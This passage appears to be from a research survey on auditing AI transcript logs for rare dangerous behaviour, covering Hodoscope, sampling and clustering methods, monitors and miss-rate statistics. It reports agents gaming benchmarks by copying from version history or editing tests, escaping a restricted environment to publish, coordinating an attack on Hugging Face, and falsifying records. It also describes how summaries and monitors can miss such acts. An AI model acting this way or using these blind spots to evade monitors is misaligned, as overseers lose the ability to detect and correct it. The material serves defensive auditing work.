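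In another use, Claude scored each conversation from 1 to 5 for how concerning it was, and the researchers compared each cluster's average score with the share that Anthropic's safety classifiers had flagged. They found that the classifiers often missed translations of sexually explicit text. However, an average can hide a small group of dangerous conversations within a cluster. The published plot omits clusters with an average below 1.75, so if harmless conversations score 1 and dangerous ones score 5, a cluster of 100 needs 19 dangerous conversations to appear. An auditor should sort clusters by their highest score as well as their average.

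### How Hodoscope compares sets of runs

In *Hodoscope*, Ziqian Zhong, Shashwat Saxena and Aditi Raghunathan built a tool for finding misbehaviour that nobody has described yet. Their idea is that misbehaviour is often more common in some runs than in others. For example, a strong model might cheat in ways that a weaker one doesn't, or a model might exploit a flaw that exists in only one test. The analyst therefore chooses at least two sets of runs to compare, such as runs by different models on the same tasks.

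1. The tool splits each run into actions, such as running a command or editing a file.
2. A language model summarises each action in two lines of about ten words, one for what the agent did and one for the likely reason.
3. An embedding model turns each summary into 3,072 numbers. A method called t-SNE then reduces these to a position on a flat map, where similar actions usually lie close together.
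4. The tool estimates how crowded each part of the map is for each set of runs, and subtracts the average for the other sets.

If $\hat f_g(p)$ is the estimated density of set g at point p, and there are K sets, the difference is

$$\Delta_g(p)=\hat f_g(p)-\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{g'\neq g}\hat f_{g'}(p)$$

Areas with a positive difference are red on the map. A reviewer clicks on points in these areas, reads the actions and decides whether anything is wrong.

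The tool can also produce a reading list of actions. It starts with the action at the most distinctive place. To choose each later action, it multiplies a weight based on Δ by the distance to the nearest action already on the list, and picks the action with the highest product. Multiplying by distance stops the list from filling up with copies of the same action.

### Three tests

The researchers tried the tool on about 63,700 actions from three coding benchmarks. In Commit0, an agent has to rewrite code that the benchmark's makers removed from a software library. In ImpossibleBench, an agent can pass the tasks only by cheating. SWE-bench uses real software bugs, and an outdated set-up had accidentally left the fixes where agents could find them.

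They then measured how many actions a reviewer would read before reaching a clear case of misbehaviour. Lower numbers are better:

| | Commit0 | ImpossibleBench | SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs under review | MiniMax-M2.5 | GPT-5 on impossible tasks | iQuest-Coder-V1 |
| Compared with | 14 other models | GPT-5 on the original tasks | Four other models |
| Actions under review | 940 | 26,375 | 4,006 |
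| Misbehaviour | Using the version history | Editing the tests | Using the version history |
| Share of those actions | 17.3% | 1.1% | 3.3% |
| First hit with Hodoscope | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| First hit in random order | 6 | 91 | 29 |
| First hit with HDBSCAN | 4 | 20 | 87 |
| First hit without comparing sets | 1 | 62 | 4 |
| First hit without summaries | 3 | 8 | 31 |

The 3.3% for SWE-bench covers two commands that show past changes to the code. One of them, "git log", accounts for 79 actions (2.0%), which formed a cluster that was easy to see on the map.

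The ranks are averages over ten repeats, each using a random half of the actions. So the tool still works on a random half that contains many examples, and the halves here contained at least 66 on average.

Comparing sets mattered most on ImpossibleBench, where the misbehaviour was rarest. An auditor with only one log would therefore need a second to compare it with, perhaps from an older model or the previous month. If the behaviour is equally common in both logs, subtracting one from the other removes the signal.

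HDBSCAN did worse on all three benchmarks, even though the researchers used the correct answers to choose its minimum cluster size. On SWE-bench it did worse than reading in random order. They clustered the comparison runs, then ranked the actions under review by how poorly they fitted those clusters, which treats a harmless oddity the same as a concentrated pattern. The test covers only this use of HDBSCAN, on a flat map, so it doesn't rule out density-based clustering in general. But the best minimum sizes were 128, 256 and 2, and an auditor couldn't have chosen them without the correct answers.

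### What the tool discovered in Commit0

The Commit0 result was new. A red area on the map for MiniMax-M2.5 contained actions that searched the version history, and the reviewers saw that the agent was finding the removed code and copying it. After they reported this, the maintainers removed the history and tested the models again:

| Model | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 50.0% | 18.8% |
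| MiniMax-M2.1 | 25.0% | 12.5% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 62.5% | 50.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Reasoner | 31.2% | 18.8% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 18.8% | 6.2% |

MiniMax-M2.5 also took much longer, at 1,404 seconds instead of 376, which fits the idea that it had been copying. The evidence for the other models is weaker. Every score is a multiple of one-sixteenth, so if there were 16 tasks, each of those four models lost only two. A difference of two tasks could come partly from chance. (MiniMax-M2.1 also became much slower, which supports copying in its case.)

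The other two tests rediscovered known problems. Zhong and Raghunathan had helped to create ImpossibleBench, so they knew what kind of cheating to expect there. But the map did place agents that edited tests apart from agents that added special cases to the code. An auditor should therefore expect that cheating may be split across several clusters, each smaller than the total number of examples.

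### The summary decides what groups together

Without summaries, the first hit on SWE-bench moved from rank 3 to rank 31, slightly worse than random order, even though the actions, embedding model and comparison were the same. This is probably because raw actions contain file names and code, which make actions from the same project look similar. The summary prompt tells the model to leave out such details, so that reading a file looks the same in any project.

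Leaving incidental details out of the summaries makes scattered instances of a behaviour look more alike, but one of the omitted details may be what makes an action dangerous. If an agent deletes a monitoring log, a summary without file names might read "deleted a file, for cleaning up the workspace". Clustering would then group the action with thousands of harmless deletions. An auditor worried about tampering could tell the summariser to always mention logs, permissions and monitoring, but this requires some idea of what to look for.

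Having summaries matters more than using a better model to write them. With an older, cheaper summariser and a different embedding model, the first hits came at ranks 2, 2 and 4.

A model can also describe an action correctly but miss what is wrong with it. When the researchers showed Claude Opus 4.6 an agent's search of the version history, it called the search "a routine investigation step". It identified the problem immediately after they explained the exploit. A model might well title a cluster of such actions "Inspect version history", which wouldn't alarm anyone who read only titles. Hodoscope reduces this risk by having people read the original actions.

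Their findings can improve automatic monitors, though not always. The researchers added six examples of cheating from the map to the instructions of several monitors. For GPT-4.1, the chance of scoring a random cheating run above a random honest one rose from 0.68 to 0.71. For a stronger monitor, GPT-5.4-mini with high reasoning, it fell from 0.97 to 0.93, and the share of cheating caught at a 5% false-alarm rate fell from 86% to 58%. The examples may have led this monitor to overlook other kinds of cheating.

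OpenAI has tried looking for faults before clustering. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a method in which a model looks for conversations where the user's mood gets worse and explains what the assistant did wrong. Software then groups the explanations. In one type of fault, the assistant promised to work in the background, which it couldn't do, and later invented progress. Grouping by topic would scatter these conversations because they can be about anything, but the explanations would be similar.

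Conversations in which the mood worsened were about twice as likely to break OpenAI's rules for its models. Sheahan tested the themes by checking that they matched known differences between GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, such as a less warm tone. These differences are in common behaviours, so the test gives little evidence about rare ones. The model also has to spot each fault before the clustering starts. An agent that works alone for hours may have no user whose mood could change, and an agent that hides its actions well may leave the user satisfied.

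### From 1% to 0.005%

The rarest behaviour in the three tests made up 1.1% of the actions under review, more than 200 times the dangerous group's share in the running example. In a log of a million transcripts, 1.1% would be about 11,000. If the behaviour in ImpossibleBench had been as rare as the dangerous group, the 26,375 actions would have included only one or two examples. The SWE-bench runs would probably have contained none.

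If 50 transcripts in a million show a dangerous behaviour, a reviewer reading in random order must read about 19,600 on average to find the first. Hodoscope reduced the reading by a factor of 6 to 23 in its tests. The same reduction here would leave between 850 and 3,300 transcripts to read, which is feasible, but there is little reason to expect it for a behaviour this rare. The researchers warn that a behaviour in very few runs may not form a visible cluster on the map.

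This is because the tool estimates density by placing a small bump on each point, as the density version of sketch and validate does. Suppose two sets each have a million points spread evenly over a round map, and one set also has 50 dangerous points, all in one spot. With the researchers' rule for bump width, those 50 points would raise the density there by about 2%. Chance differences between the two sets are also about 2%, so the spot wouldn't stand out. Under the same assumptions, the misbehaviour in ImpossibleBench would raise the density by about 120%, compared with chance differences of 8%.

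Narrower bumps would help if the group's points are close together. At a fifth of the width, the 50 points would change the density by roughly half. But the map would have thousands of separate spots, and chance alone would probably produce a difference of about 40% in at least one of them. The auditor would therefore have a list of candidates to read, perhaps with the dangerous group near the top.

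Clustering actions also makes the dangerous share smaller. If each run has 100 actions, and switching off logging takes one of them, the dangerous actions are 50 in 100 million. The cost rises too. The researchers paid about $35 to process 11,855 actions, so 100 million would cost about $300,000 at that rate. A cheaper summariser would reduce the cost, but the dangerous actions would be just as rare.

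### Which cases do real incidents belong to?

OpenAI began to publish regular reports of misbehaviour by its models in September 2026. Forlini's *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (2026) covers the first six. By mid-October there were 19, according to Forlini's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Here are some of them, along with incidents that OpenAI or outside researchers described elsewhere:

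| What happened | Reported scale | Case |
|---|---|---|
| A model in training left itself notes to disregard its normal constraints | 27 times in one training run | Repeated, or scattered if the tasks differed |
| A model uploaded a file so that it could cite it as a source | Several times | Scattered |
| A model made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet it had found | One event | Single |
| A model published its results on a public site after instructions to post them only on Slack | One event | Single |
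| Agents that were supposed to work separately shared a message board and attacked the company Hugging Face | About 1,200 agents on the board | Single at first, then repeated and partly split |
| Agents used a dormant German wiki as a message board | About 17,000 posts | Repeated and partly split |

The 27 notes are the closest match to the running example, which has nearly twice as many items. An auditor would have needed to sample about 31% of the training run for a 95% chance of including at least five of the notes. Whether those notes would then form a cluster depends on the summaries, because a note can be a small part of a transcript about something else.

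The single events would also have been hard to find by clustering, because a summary can leave out what made them violations. The model that published its results had solved a problem in training language models and posted the solution as a proposed change to a shared code project, which coding agents do all the time. This was a violation because the model had been told to use only Slack and had spent an hour finding a way out of its restricted environment. A summary that mentioned only the posting would have placed the event among ordinary work.

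The attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data sets, shows how one case can become another. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it began with a single event on 12 May, when an agent left a note in a shared software store asking others for a missing file. OpenAI's security team later rebuilt the store, which happened to delete the messages, but an agent started a new message board on 8 July.

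*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that within a few hours, more than 50 agents had joined the new board and sent over a thousand messages. By the afternoon of 11 July, roughly 700 agents were taking part in the attack. In total, about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI had started used the board. That is between 1% and 12%, a share at which Hodoscope has worked, but the group only became that large once the attack was under way. To give a useful warning, the clustering would have had to find the first 50 agents within about two days.

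OpenAI discovered the attack without clustering, after a security alert on 19 July drew attention to unusual use of login credentials. OpenAI says that its monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes down, would have raised an alarm more than a day before the breach if they had been running on these tests. Such monitors check transcripts one at a time. Many transcripts were incriminating on their own, because agents wrote that their actions were probably unauthorised. So although the agents had divided up the work, much of the violation was visible without comparing transcripts.

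Wijk and colleagues didn't use clustering to find the relevant transcripts either. OpenAI selected most of them with a text search for the board's address and the letters "zz", which agents put at the start of their messages. The search was very effective, but it was possible only because the investigators already knew about the board. They did group one leading agent's assignments into six types, which helped describe the attack after it was discovered.

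People outside OpenAI discovered the posts on the wiki. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that researchers rebuilt the deleted pages from the site's edit history. The wiki had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, so 17,000 posts were easy to notice. In OpenAI's logs, the same posts would have been scattered among the records of many separate tasks.

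The Hugging Face transcripts also raise a problem for any method that relies on summaries. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified part of the record in about 7% of the transcripts. An agent could appear to run one command while running another. The examples they found were small, obvious tests, and the setup steps remained visible. But if a more careful forgery misled the summariser, the summary would describe a harmless action, and the embedding would place it with other harmless actions. Most of these transcripts were also very long, often many millions of tokens, so a two-sentence summary would probably describe the assigned task and leave out the message board.

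We can't use the disclosed incidents to estimate how common each case is. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 incidents, which METR chose because they were interesting and well described by their sources. In its own tests, METR found more than 100 solutions that involved cheating but included only 18 incidents from those tests. Several entries that look like single events could therefore belong to larger groups. METR also can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies didn't report or didn't notice.

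## Which other ways of sampling and searching find small groups?

The dangerous group's expected share of a uniform sample is 0.005%, the same as its share of the log. To raise that share, an auditor has to favour some transcripts over others without knowing which are dangerous. The available clues are how far a transcript lies from the rest, how empty the space around it is, how suspicious a monitor rates it, and how closely it resembles something the auditor has already found. Using these clues across a whole log requires software to process every transcript at least briefly, so the methods below reduce only the clustering and close reading that follow.

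### Weighting transcripts by their share of the cost

A coreset is a small weighted sample that gives nearly the same k-means cost as the full data for every possible choice of centres, including bad ones. If P is the full data and Ω is the coreset, then for every set S of k centres,

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathrm{cost}(P,S)\le \mathrm{cost}(\Omega,S)\le(1+\varepsilon)\,\mathrm{cost}(P,S)$$

Bansal, Cohen-Addad and colleagues (2024), in *Sensitivity Sampling for k-Means*, study the standard way to build one, which favours the items that could matter most to the cost. The sensitivity of an item p is the largest share of the total cost that it could account for under any choice of centres:

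$$s(p)=\max_{S}\frac{\min_{c\in S}\lVert p-c\rVert^2}{\sum_{q\in P}\min_{c\in S}\lVert q-c\rVert^2}$$

Exact sensitivities take too long to compute, so the software usually makes a rough clustering and uses it to calculate an upper bound on each item's sensitivity. *Sets Clustering* (2020) describes the general method, which draws items at random in proportion to their bounds and then reweights them. An item with ten times the chance of selection gets a tenth of the weight, which keeps the sample's estimate of the clustering error right on average.

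Suppose the rough clustering has 100 clusters of about 10,000 transcripts, and one of them contains the dangerous group. The software draws 10,000 times, half in proportion to squared distance from the rough centre and half in equal numbers from each rough cluster. If the dangerous transcripts are ten times as far from their centre as a typical transcript, about 25 of the draws will be dangerous transcripts. A uniform sample of the same size would contain 0.5 on average.

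Few text embeddings allow such large distances, though. With vectors of length 1 and an average squared distance of 0.5, a transcript at right angles to its cluster's centre has a squared distance of 1.5, only three times the average. The same procedure would then select one dangerous transcript on average, twice as many as uniform sampling but still too few to form a cluster.

The weights also undo the enrichment when k-means runs on the sample. In the favourable case, the group's 25 draws carry the weight of about 50 transcripts, while a harmless cluster carries the weight of 10,000, so the group still has to lie about 11.3 standard deviations away to get its own centre. If the auditor drops the weights, the harmless cluster counts as only about 100 points and the threshold falls to about 2 standard deviations. The unweighted sample can't be used to estimate the k-means objective, but an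 auditor looking for a small group doesn't need that estimate.

The guarantee doesn't ensure that the coreset includes the dangerous group either. Bansal and colleagues prove that about k/ε² items are enough when the data have clearly separated clusters, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. Other data can require up to √k times as many. With k = 100, a coreset of 10,000 corresponds to an ε of about 10% at best. Even in the favourable case, the dangerous group can account for only about 1% of the clustering objective, so a sample with no dangerous transcripts could easily meet a 10% guarantee. Reducing ε to 0.5% would take 4 million items, four times the size of the log.

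The proof in *Approximation Preserving Coresets* (2026) uses the fact that sensitivity sampling takes enough items from every cluster of the rough first solution. This property seems more promising, but if the first solution put the 50 dangerous transcripts in with household chemistry, the sample will contain plenty of household chemistry and perhaps none of the 50.

### Drawing evenly over the space

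Density-biased sampling, which Christopher Palmer and Christos Faloutsos proposed in 2000, thins out the crowded parts of the data. The software divides the space into bins and gives an item in a bin of $n_b$ items a chance of selection proportional to

$$n_b^{-e}$$

Setting e = 0 gives uniform sampling, while e = 1 makes every bin contribute the same number of items on average. If the log fills 1,000 bins of similar size and one bin contains only the dangerous group, a sample of 10,000 with e = 1 contains ten of the group's 50 items. With e = 0.5, it contains about two.

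Hie, Cho and colleagues (2019) developed a fast version for biology in *Geometric Sketching Compactly Summarizes the Single-Cell Transcriptomic Landscape*. Their data record how active each gene is in each cell, so every cell is a point in a space with many dimensions. The algorithm covers the occupied parts of this space with equal-sized boxes and picks cells at random from each box, as MIT News explains in *New approach could accelerate efforts to catalog vast numbers of cells*. A box has the same weight whether it holds one cell or 1,000.

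The aim is to leave no cell far from the sample. The usual measure of success is the Hausdorff distance, the largest distance from any item in the data X to its nearest neighbour in the sample S:

$$d_H(X,S)=\max_{x\in X}\,\min_{s\in S}\lVert x-s\rVert$$

This is a much better quantity for an auditor to control than the k-means cost, because it depends on the worst-covered item rather than on a total. If every dangerous transcript is farther than $d_H$ from every harmless one, the sample must include at least one dangerous transcript, however small the group is.

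A single harmless transcript far from all the others, such as a page of garbled text, could make $d_H$ larger than the gap around the dangerous group. The guarantee would then not apply to the group. Researchers often use a robust version of the distance that ignores the worst-covered items, but if it ignored 0.01% of a million transcripts, those 100 could include the whole dangerous group.

### Rare cells, where the answers are known

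Biologists can test these methods properly because they often know each cell's type. Do, Elbassioni and Canzar (2020) describe the best-known success in *Sphetcher*. Hie and colleagues drew a geometric sketch of 20,000 cells from a set of 254,941 umbilical cord blood cells, clustered it, and found a rare population of inflammatory macrophages, a kind of immune cell. Neither clustering a uniform sample nor clustering the full data revealed them. Hie and colleagues then confirmed the discovery in the laboratory.

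The 8% sample revealed more than the full data, Do and colleagues think, because the inflammatory cells were hard to see among the more abundant inactive macrophages. Geometric sketching removes most of the common cells, so the rare ones make up a larger share of what remains. The k-means formula shows the same effect, although Do and colleagues used a different clustering algorithm in their tests. A group of 50 transcripts beside a cluster of 10,000 needs a separation of 11.3 standard deviations, whereas a group of ten beside a cluster of 100 needs only 2.6.

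Do and colleagues found a similar cluster of macrophages with their own method, which uses spheres instead of boxes. It looks for the smallest radius at which a given number of spheres can cover every cell, then keeps the cell at the centre of each sphere. When they clustered the samples from both methods and checked the clusters against known cell types, the sphere method did as well as geometric sketching or better in 33 of 36 comparisons. On two million cells, it took about 16 minutes, compared with about 30 for geometric sketching, so either would be feasible for a million transcripts.

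Yang, Schreiber and colleagues (2020), in *Submodular sketches of single-cell RNA-seq measurements*, counted how many cells of the rarest type each method kept, using four data sets from the original tests of geometric sketching. The last column gives the number that a uniform 1% sample would contain on average:

| Data | Cells | Cells of the rarest type | Share | In a uniform 1% sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
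| Mixture of two cell lines | 4,185 | 28 | 0.67% | 0.3 |
| Human blood cells | 68,579 | 262 | 0.38% | 2.6 |
| Mouse nervous system | 465,281 | 2,777 | 0.60% | 28 |
| Adult mouse brain | 665,858 | 1,695 | 0.25% | 17 |

Yang and colleagues tried a different rule, which chooses the sample A that maximises

$$f(A)=\sum_u\sqrt{\sum_{a\in A}x_u(a)}$$

where $x_u(a)$ is the activity of gene u in cell a. The first unit of activity in a gene adds 1 to the score, but going from 100 units to 101 adds only 0.05. The rule therefore prefers cells with active genes that the sample hardly covers yet. Two programs that use it kept more of the rarest cells than geometric sketching did on all four data sets, often by a large margin. (One of the researchers has a financial interest in the better program, but the other one is free and also beat geometric sketching.)

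This rule requires numbers that are never negative, so it might suit an auditor who has sparse-autoencoder features rather than ordinary embeddings, which have negative coordinates. If a dangerous behaviour activated a feature that few other transcripts activate, its first few examples would add a lot to the score. The first few examples of a feature that appears only in typing errors would add just as much. None of these studies tested the rule on transcripts.

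More recent studies are less favourable to even coverage. *Benchmarking sketching methods on spatial transcriptomics data* (Gingerich, Goods and Frost, 2025) tested it on data that include each cell's position in the tissue as well as its gene activity. On breast cancer data, the paper compared uniform sampling with geometric sketching and scSampler, which tries to keep the selected cells as far apart as possible. When these two methods used gene activity to select cells, they covered the range of gene activity much better than uniform sampling did. But at sample sizes from 1% to 20%, clusters from their samples matched the known labels less well than clusters from uniform samples.

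One possible reason, according to *SKIM* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), is that methods that aim for coverage select too many cells at the edges of the data, where both rare and abnormal cells lie. The paper's alternative trains a neural network to reconstruct each cell's gene activity and tracks the error during training. It discards cells whose errors stay erratic, assuming that a real rare type is coherent enough for the network to learn. It then clusters the remaining cells by their error histories and samples from the clusters according to size. This method beat four coverage methods across tasks on nine data sets.

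In an audit, that assumption would help find 50 similar transcripts, but it could make the method discard a single dangerous event, which may look abnormal because nothing else resembles it. An auditor who used such a method should have someone read the transcripts it discards.

### Why text may behave differently

According to MIT News, geometric sketching works because common and rare cell types with similar gene diversity take up roughly the same volume. A common type has 1,000 cells in the space where a rare one has ten. Transcripts may not follow this pattern. Requests for help with code vary so much that they could fill thousands of boxes, while 50 accounts that paste in the same harmful prompt could fill one. A sample with one transcript per box would then include only one of the 50, so repeated misuse, normally the easiest kind to cluster, would look like an isolated case.

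Having many dimensions is also a problem. Cutting 14 directions in half gives 16,384 boxes, more than a sample of 10,000 can cover. If the software cuts many more directions, nearly every transcript gets its own box, and weighting the boxes equally amounts to sampling uniformly. Biologists avoid this by first reducing the data with PCA. Yang and colleagues' tests of geometric sketching used 100 numbers per cell, and Bai and colleagues' tests used 50. But PCA could erase the gap between a group as small as 50 in a million and the rest of the data before sampling starts, as it can with activations.

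The groups in the biological tests were also less rare. The smallest share in the table is 0.25%, about 50 times the dangerous group's 0.005%. The macrophage result shows that sampling for coverage can reveal a group that clustering everything misses, but it doesn't show that this would work in text for a group as rare as the dangerous one.

The closest test on AI logs comes from *Hodoscope*. One stripped-down version of the tool ignored how crowded the map was and simply chose each action to be as far as possible from those already on the reading list. The average position of the first clear case of misbehaviour was:

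| | Commit0 | ImpossibleBench | SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread by distance alone | 11 | 149 | 40 |
| Random order | 6 | 91 | 29 |

Zhong and colleagues write that spreading by distance alone did worse than random order on two of the three benchmarks, but in their results its average is worse on all three. Each difference is only about one or two standard errors, because the results varied so much between the ten repeats. The test is therefore better evidence that spreading by distance doesn't help than that it does harm.

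Sampling more from crowded areas, the opposite of density-biased sampling, worked much better in the same tests. This is probably because the misbehaviour made up at least 1% of the actions and formed its own crowded areas, while the most distant actions were unusual but harmless. The tool also measured distance on a flat map, where the distance between far-apart points means little, so sampling for coverage in the full embedding could do better.

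### Filtering first

A monitor that reads one transcript at a time can provide evidence that doesn't depend on geometry. If it flags 1% of the log, including 40 of the 50 dangerous transcripts, then dangerous transcripts make up 0.4% of those flagged, 80 times their share of the full log. In general, if the monitor catches a fraction r of the group and flags a fraction f of the log, the group's share is r/f times as large among the flagged transcripts as in the full log.

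The auditor can then cluster all 10,000 flagged transcripts without sampling. With about 100 transcripts per cluster, the 40 dangerous ones need a separation of only about 1.5 standard deviations to get their own centre. Reading the 100 cluster titles takes about 17 minutes, compared with 28 hours for the full log's 10,000 titles. Even without clustering, a reviewer reading the flagged transcripts in random order would reach the first dangerous one after about 240 on average, compared with 19,600 in the full log.

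Filtering need not take much more computation than summarising, since the model that summarises a transcript could score it in the same call. But the 80-fold gain may be an overestimate. The best monitor in the *Hodoscope* tests had a catch rate of 86% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. At those rates, the auditor would have 43 dangerous transcripts among about 50,000 flagged ones, which raises their share 17-fold.

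The gain disappears if the monitor flags the dangerous transcripts no more often than harmless ones. The 10,000 flagged transcripts then contain an average of 0.5 dangerous ones, the same as a random 1% draw. The monitor can do worse than a random draw if the dangerous behaviour looks especially routine, as the search of a version history did to Claude Opus 4.6.

An auditor who filters should therefore also sample the transcripts that the monitor did not flag. If all 50 dangerous transcripts are among those 990,000, the auditor needs a random sample of about 172,000 for a 95% chance of including at least five dangerous ones. The auditor would need almost the same number without a filter (174,000), so filtering only makes known kinds of harm easier to find.

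### Combining weak signals across accounts

A filter that reads one transcript at a time is also poor at detecting violations that several accounts have split between them. The monitor that Brown and colleagues built keeps a memory of earlier conversations and works on live traffic:

1. An ordinary monitor gives each new request a suspiciousness score from 0 to 1, using only the current conversation.
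2. Software embeds the conversation and compares it with the centres of the existing clusters. The conversation joins the nearest cluster, or starts a new one if none is close enough.
3. Each cluster keeps a list of its most suspicious conversations, without duplicates.
4. If the request is suspicious enough, or its cluster has gathered several moderately suspicious conversations from different sessions, a second model reads the most suspicious ones together. It then decides whether to refuse the request.

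The system stays fast because it compares each request with the centres instead of with every earlier conversation. The second model processes only a few cases, so the extra delay is negligible for about 99% of requests.

Brown and colleagues tested it on hacking exercises that one AI model had divided among several agents. They mixed the agents' conversations with 10 or 100 times as many harmless ones from coding and web-browsing agents. They compared it with a monitor, based on the same model, that judged each conversation alone. An attack counted as caught if the monitor refused any of its harmful requests, and a harmless conversation counted as a false alarm if it had at least one refusal.

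| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | One conversation at a time | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Across accounts | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | One conversation at a time | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Across accounts | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | One conversation at a time | 85.0% | 9.01% |
| 100 | Across accounts | 85.0% | 4.30% |

The last two rows matter most for a large log, because nearly all the conversations a reviewer has to read are harmless. With a false-alarm rate of 4.30%, a reviewer would have to check about 43,000 harmless transcripts in a million, and with 9.01%, about 90,000.

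The table doesn't clearly show the narrowing advantage that Brown and colleagues report. Memory adds 6 to 12 percentage points at the lower level of traffic and 11 at the higher one, but the false-alarm rates differ. In any case, the running example has about 20,000 harmless transcripts for every dangerous one, 200 times the highest ratio they tested. At that ratio, harmless conversations with moderate scores could fill a cluster's list before the dangerous ones arrive.

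Six people then spent two months trying to get past the monitor, with full access to its scores and clusters. The system flagged more harmful requests as related activity built up across sessions, both in divided attacks and in ordinary attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. However, related requests could land in neighbouring clusters, which delayed the second model's review, so the researchers matched each request to a set of related clusters instead of one. An auditor of stored logs can copy this by reading the clusters next to any suspicious one.

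This kind of monitor needs access to all the traffic. A 1% sample would contain an average of only 0.5 of the 50 dangerous transcripts, so no evidence could build up. The method also depends on the first monitor rating the individual conversations as at least mildly suspicious. The tests covered only hacking, under a policy that deliberately treated practice exercises as forbidden, so the false-alarm rates may be quite different for other kinds of harm.

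### Searching outward from one find

Once an auditor has recognised one dangerous transcript, a computer can look for similar ones by comparing its embedding with the million others. This takes about 768 million multiplications, or a fraction of a second. A search that uses each find to decide where to look next therefore needs one recognisable member of the group, whereas clustering a sample needs about five.

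For 95% confidence, this cuts the random sample from 174,000 transcripts to 58,200. If a model reads the sample and recognises 80% of the dangerous transcripts in it, the sample has to grow to about 72,700. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the model would also flag about 730 harmless transcripts. Checking the five nearest neighbours of each would add at most about 3,700 transcripts to read. The rest of the log needs only embeddings, which take far less compute than a close reading by a large model.

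The neighbours will include the rest of the group only if the embedding places the group's members close together, which it may not do when the behaviour is scattered across unrelated tasks. The auditor can instead describe the behaviour in words and look for other transcripts that fit the description. Meerkat, which Stein and colleagues introduced in April 2026, combines clustering with an AI agent that searches for violations described in words.

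Searching by description can find transcripts that share a behaviour but not a topic. Somebody has to write the description first, so the method is better suited to following up a suspicion than to finding harm that nobody has imagined. An empty result is also hard to interpret, because when an agent chooses which transcripts to open, the chance that it would open any particular one is unknown. With a random sample, the auditor can calculate the chance that it included a member of the group.

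## What can an audit state, and how can its miss rate be measured?

An auditor who reads a random sample and finds nothing dangerous can calculate an upper limit on how many dangerous transcripts the log holds. Unless the sample is large, that limit is too loose to rule out a group of 50 dangerous transcripts in a million. It also doesn't account for mistakes made by the reader or the clustering. To measure those, the auditor has to hide known groups in the log and count how many the audit finds.

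### What an empty sample rules out

If a share π of the log is dangerous, a random sample of n transcripts contains no dangerous ones with probability of about $(1-\pi)^n$. The 95% upper limit is the share at which an empty sample would have only a 5% chance. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives the exact formula, which simplifies because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3:

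$$\pi_u=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

Medical researchers call this the rule of three and use it when a trial finds no cases of a side effect. *Missing data as data* credits it to Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

With n = 10,000, the limit is 0.03%. That still allows 300 dangerous transcripts in a million, six times as many as the 50 in the running example. A sample of this size will more likely than not miss all 50. Ruling them out takes a sample of about 58,200 with no dangerous transcripts in it.

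Cancer researchers face a similar problem when they look for RNA fragments that occur in tumours but not in healthy tissue. *Normal-Tissue Absence, Rather Than Cross-Patient Prevalence, Limits a Fixed Splice-Junction Panel* reports that only 8 of 981 candidates still had enough support for their absence from healthy tissue under the 3/n limit. Most of the other fragments were so rare that a small set of healthy samples would probably have missed them anyway.

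The rule also works for parts of the data, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes for age groups in drug trials. If only 200 of the 10,000 sampled transcripts came from one customer, the limit for that customer is 1.5%, 50 times the limit for the whole log.

### When the reader misses cases

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises anyone who sees a report of zero side effects to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked. In an audit, the equivalent is the reader's sensitivity s, the share of dangerous transcripts that the reader recognises. The limit then becomes about 3/(ns):

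| Sensitivity of the reader | Dangerous transcripts still possible in a million after an empty sample of 10,000 | Sample needed to rule out a group of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 300 | 58,200 |
| 80% | 375 | 72,700 |
| 50% | 600 | 116,000 |
| 17% | 1,760 | 342,000 |

If the sensitivity is below about 6%, even reading the whole log can't rule out the group at 95% confidence.

*Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of calculation to decide how many transcripts to check for flaws in tests of AI agents. Ruling out a flaw that affects 5% or more of transcripts requires checking about 75 if people read them, assuming 80% sensitivity, or 120 if a model does, assuming 50%. Such small samples are enough because 5% is 1,000 times the dangerous group's share.

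The formula assumes that the reader has the same chance of recognising each dangerous transcript, independently of the others. That is doubtful for a group of near-identical transcripts, because a reader who misunderstands one will probably misunderstand them all. Suppose a model recognises every transcript in 80% of dangerous groups and none in the other 20%. Its average sensitivity is 80%, but it will miss 20% of the groups however many transcripts it reads.

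### Estimating how much of the log is unseen

The rule of three needs a reader who can recognise danger. Good–Turing estimation needs only a way to sort transcripts into kinds, and it estimates how much of the log belongs to kinds that the sample doesn't contain. I. J. Good and Alan Turing developed the idea while working on the Enigma cipher in the Second World War, according to *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022). The estimate is

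$$\hat M=\frac{\text{number of kinds seen exactly once}}{n}$$

This works because a transcript whose kind occurs only once in the sample would have been a surprise to someone who had read only the rest. The share of such transcripts in the sample therefore estimates the chance that the next transcript will be of a new kind. If 150 kinds occur once in a sample of 10,000, about 1.5% of the log, or 15,000 transcripts, belongs to unseen kinds.

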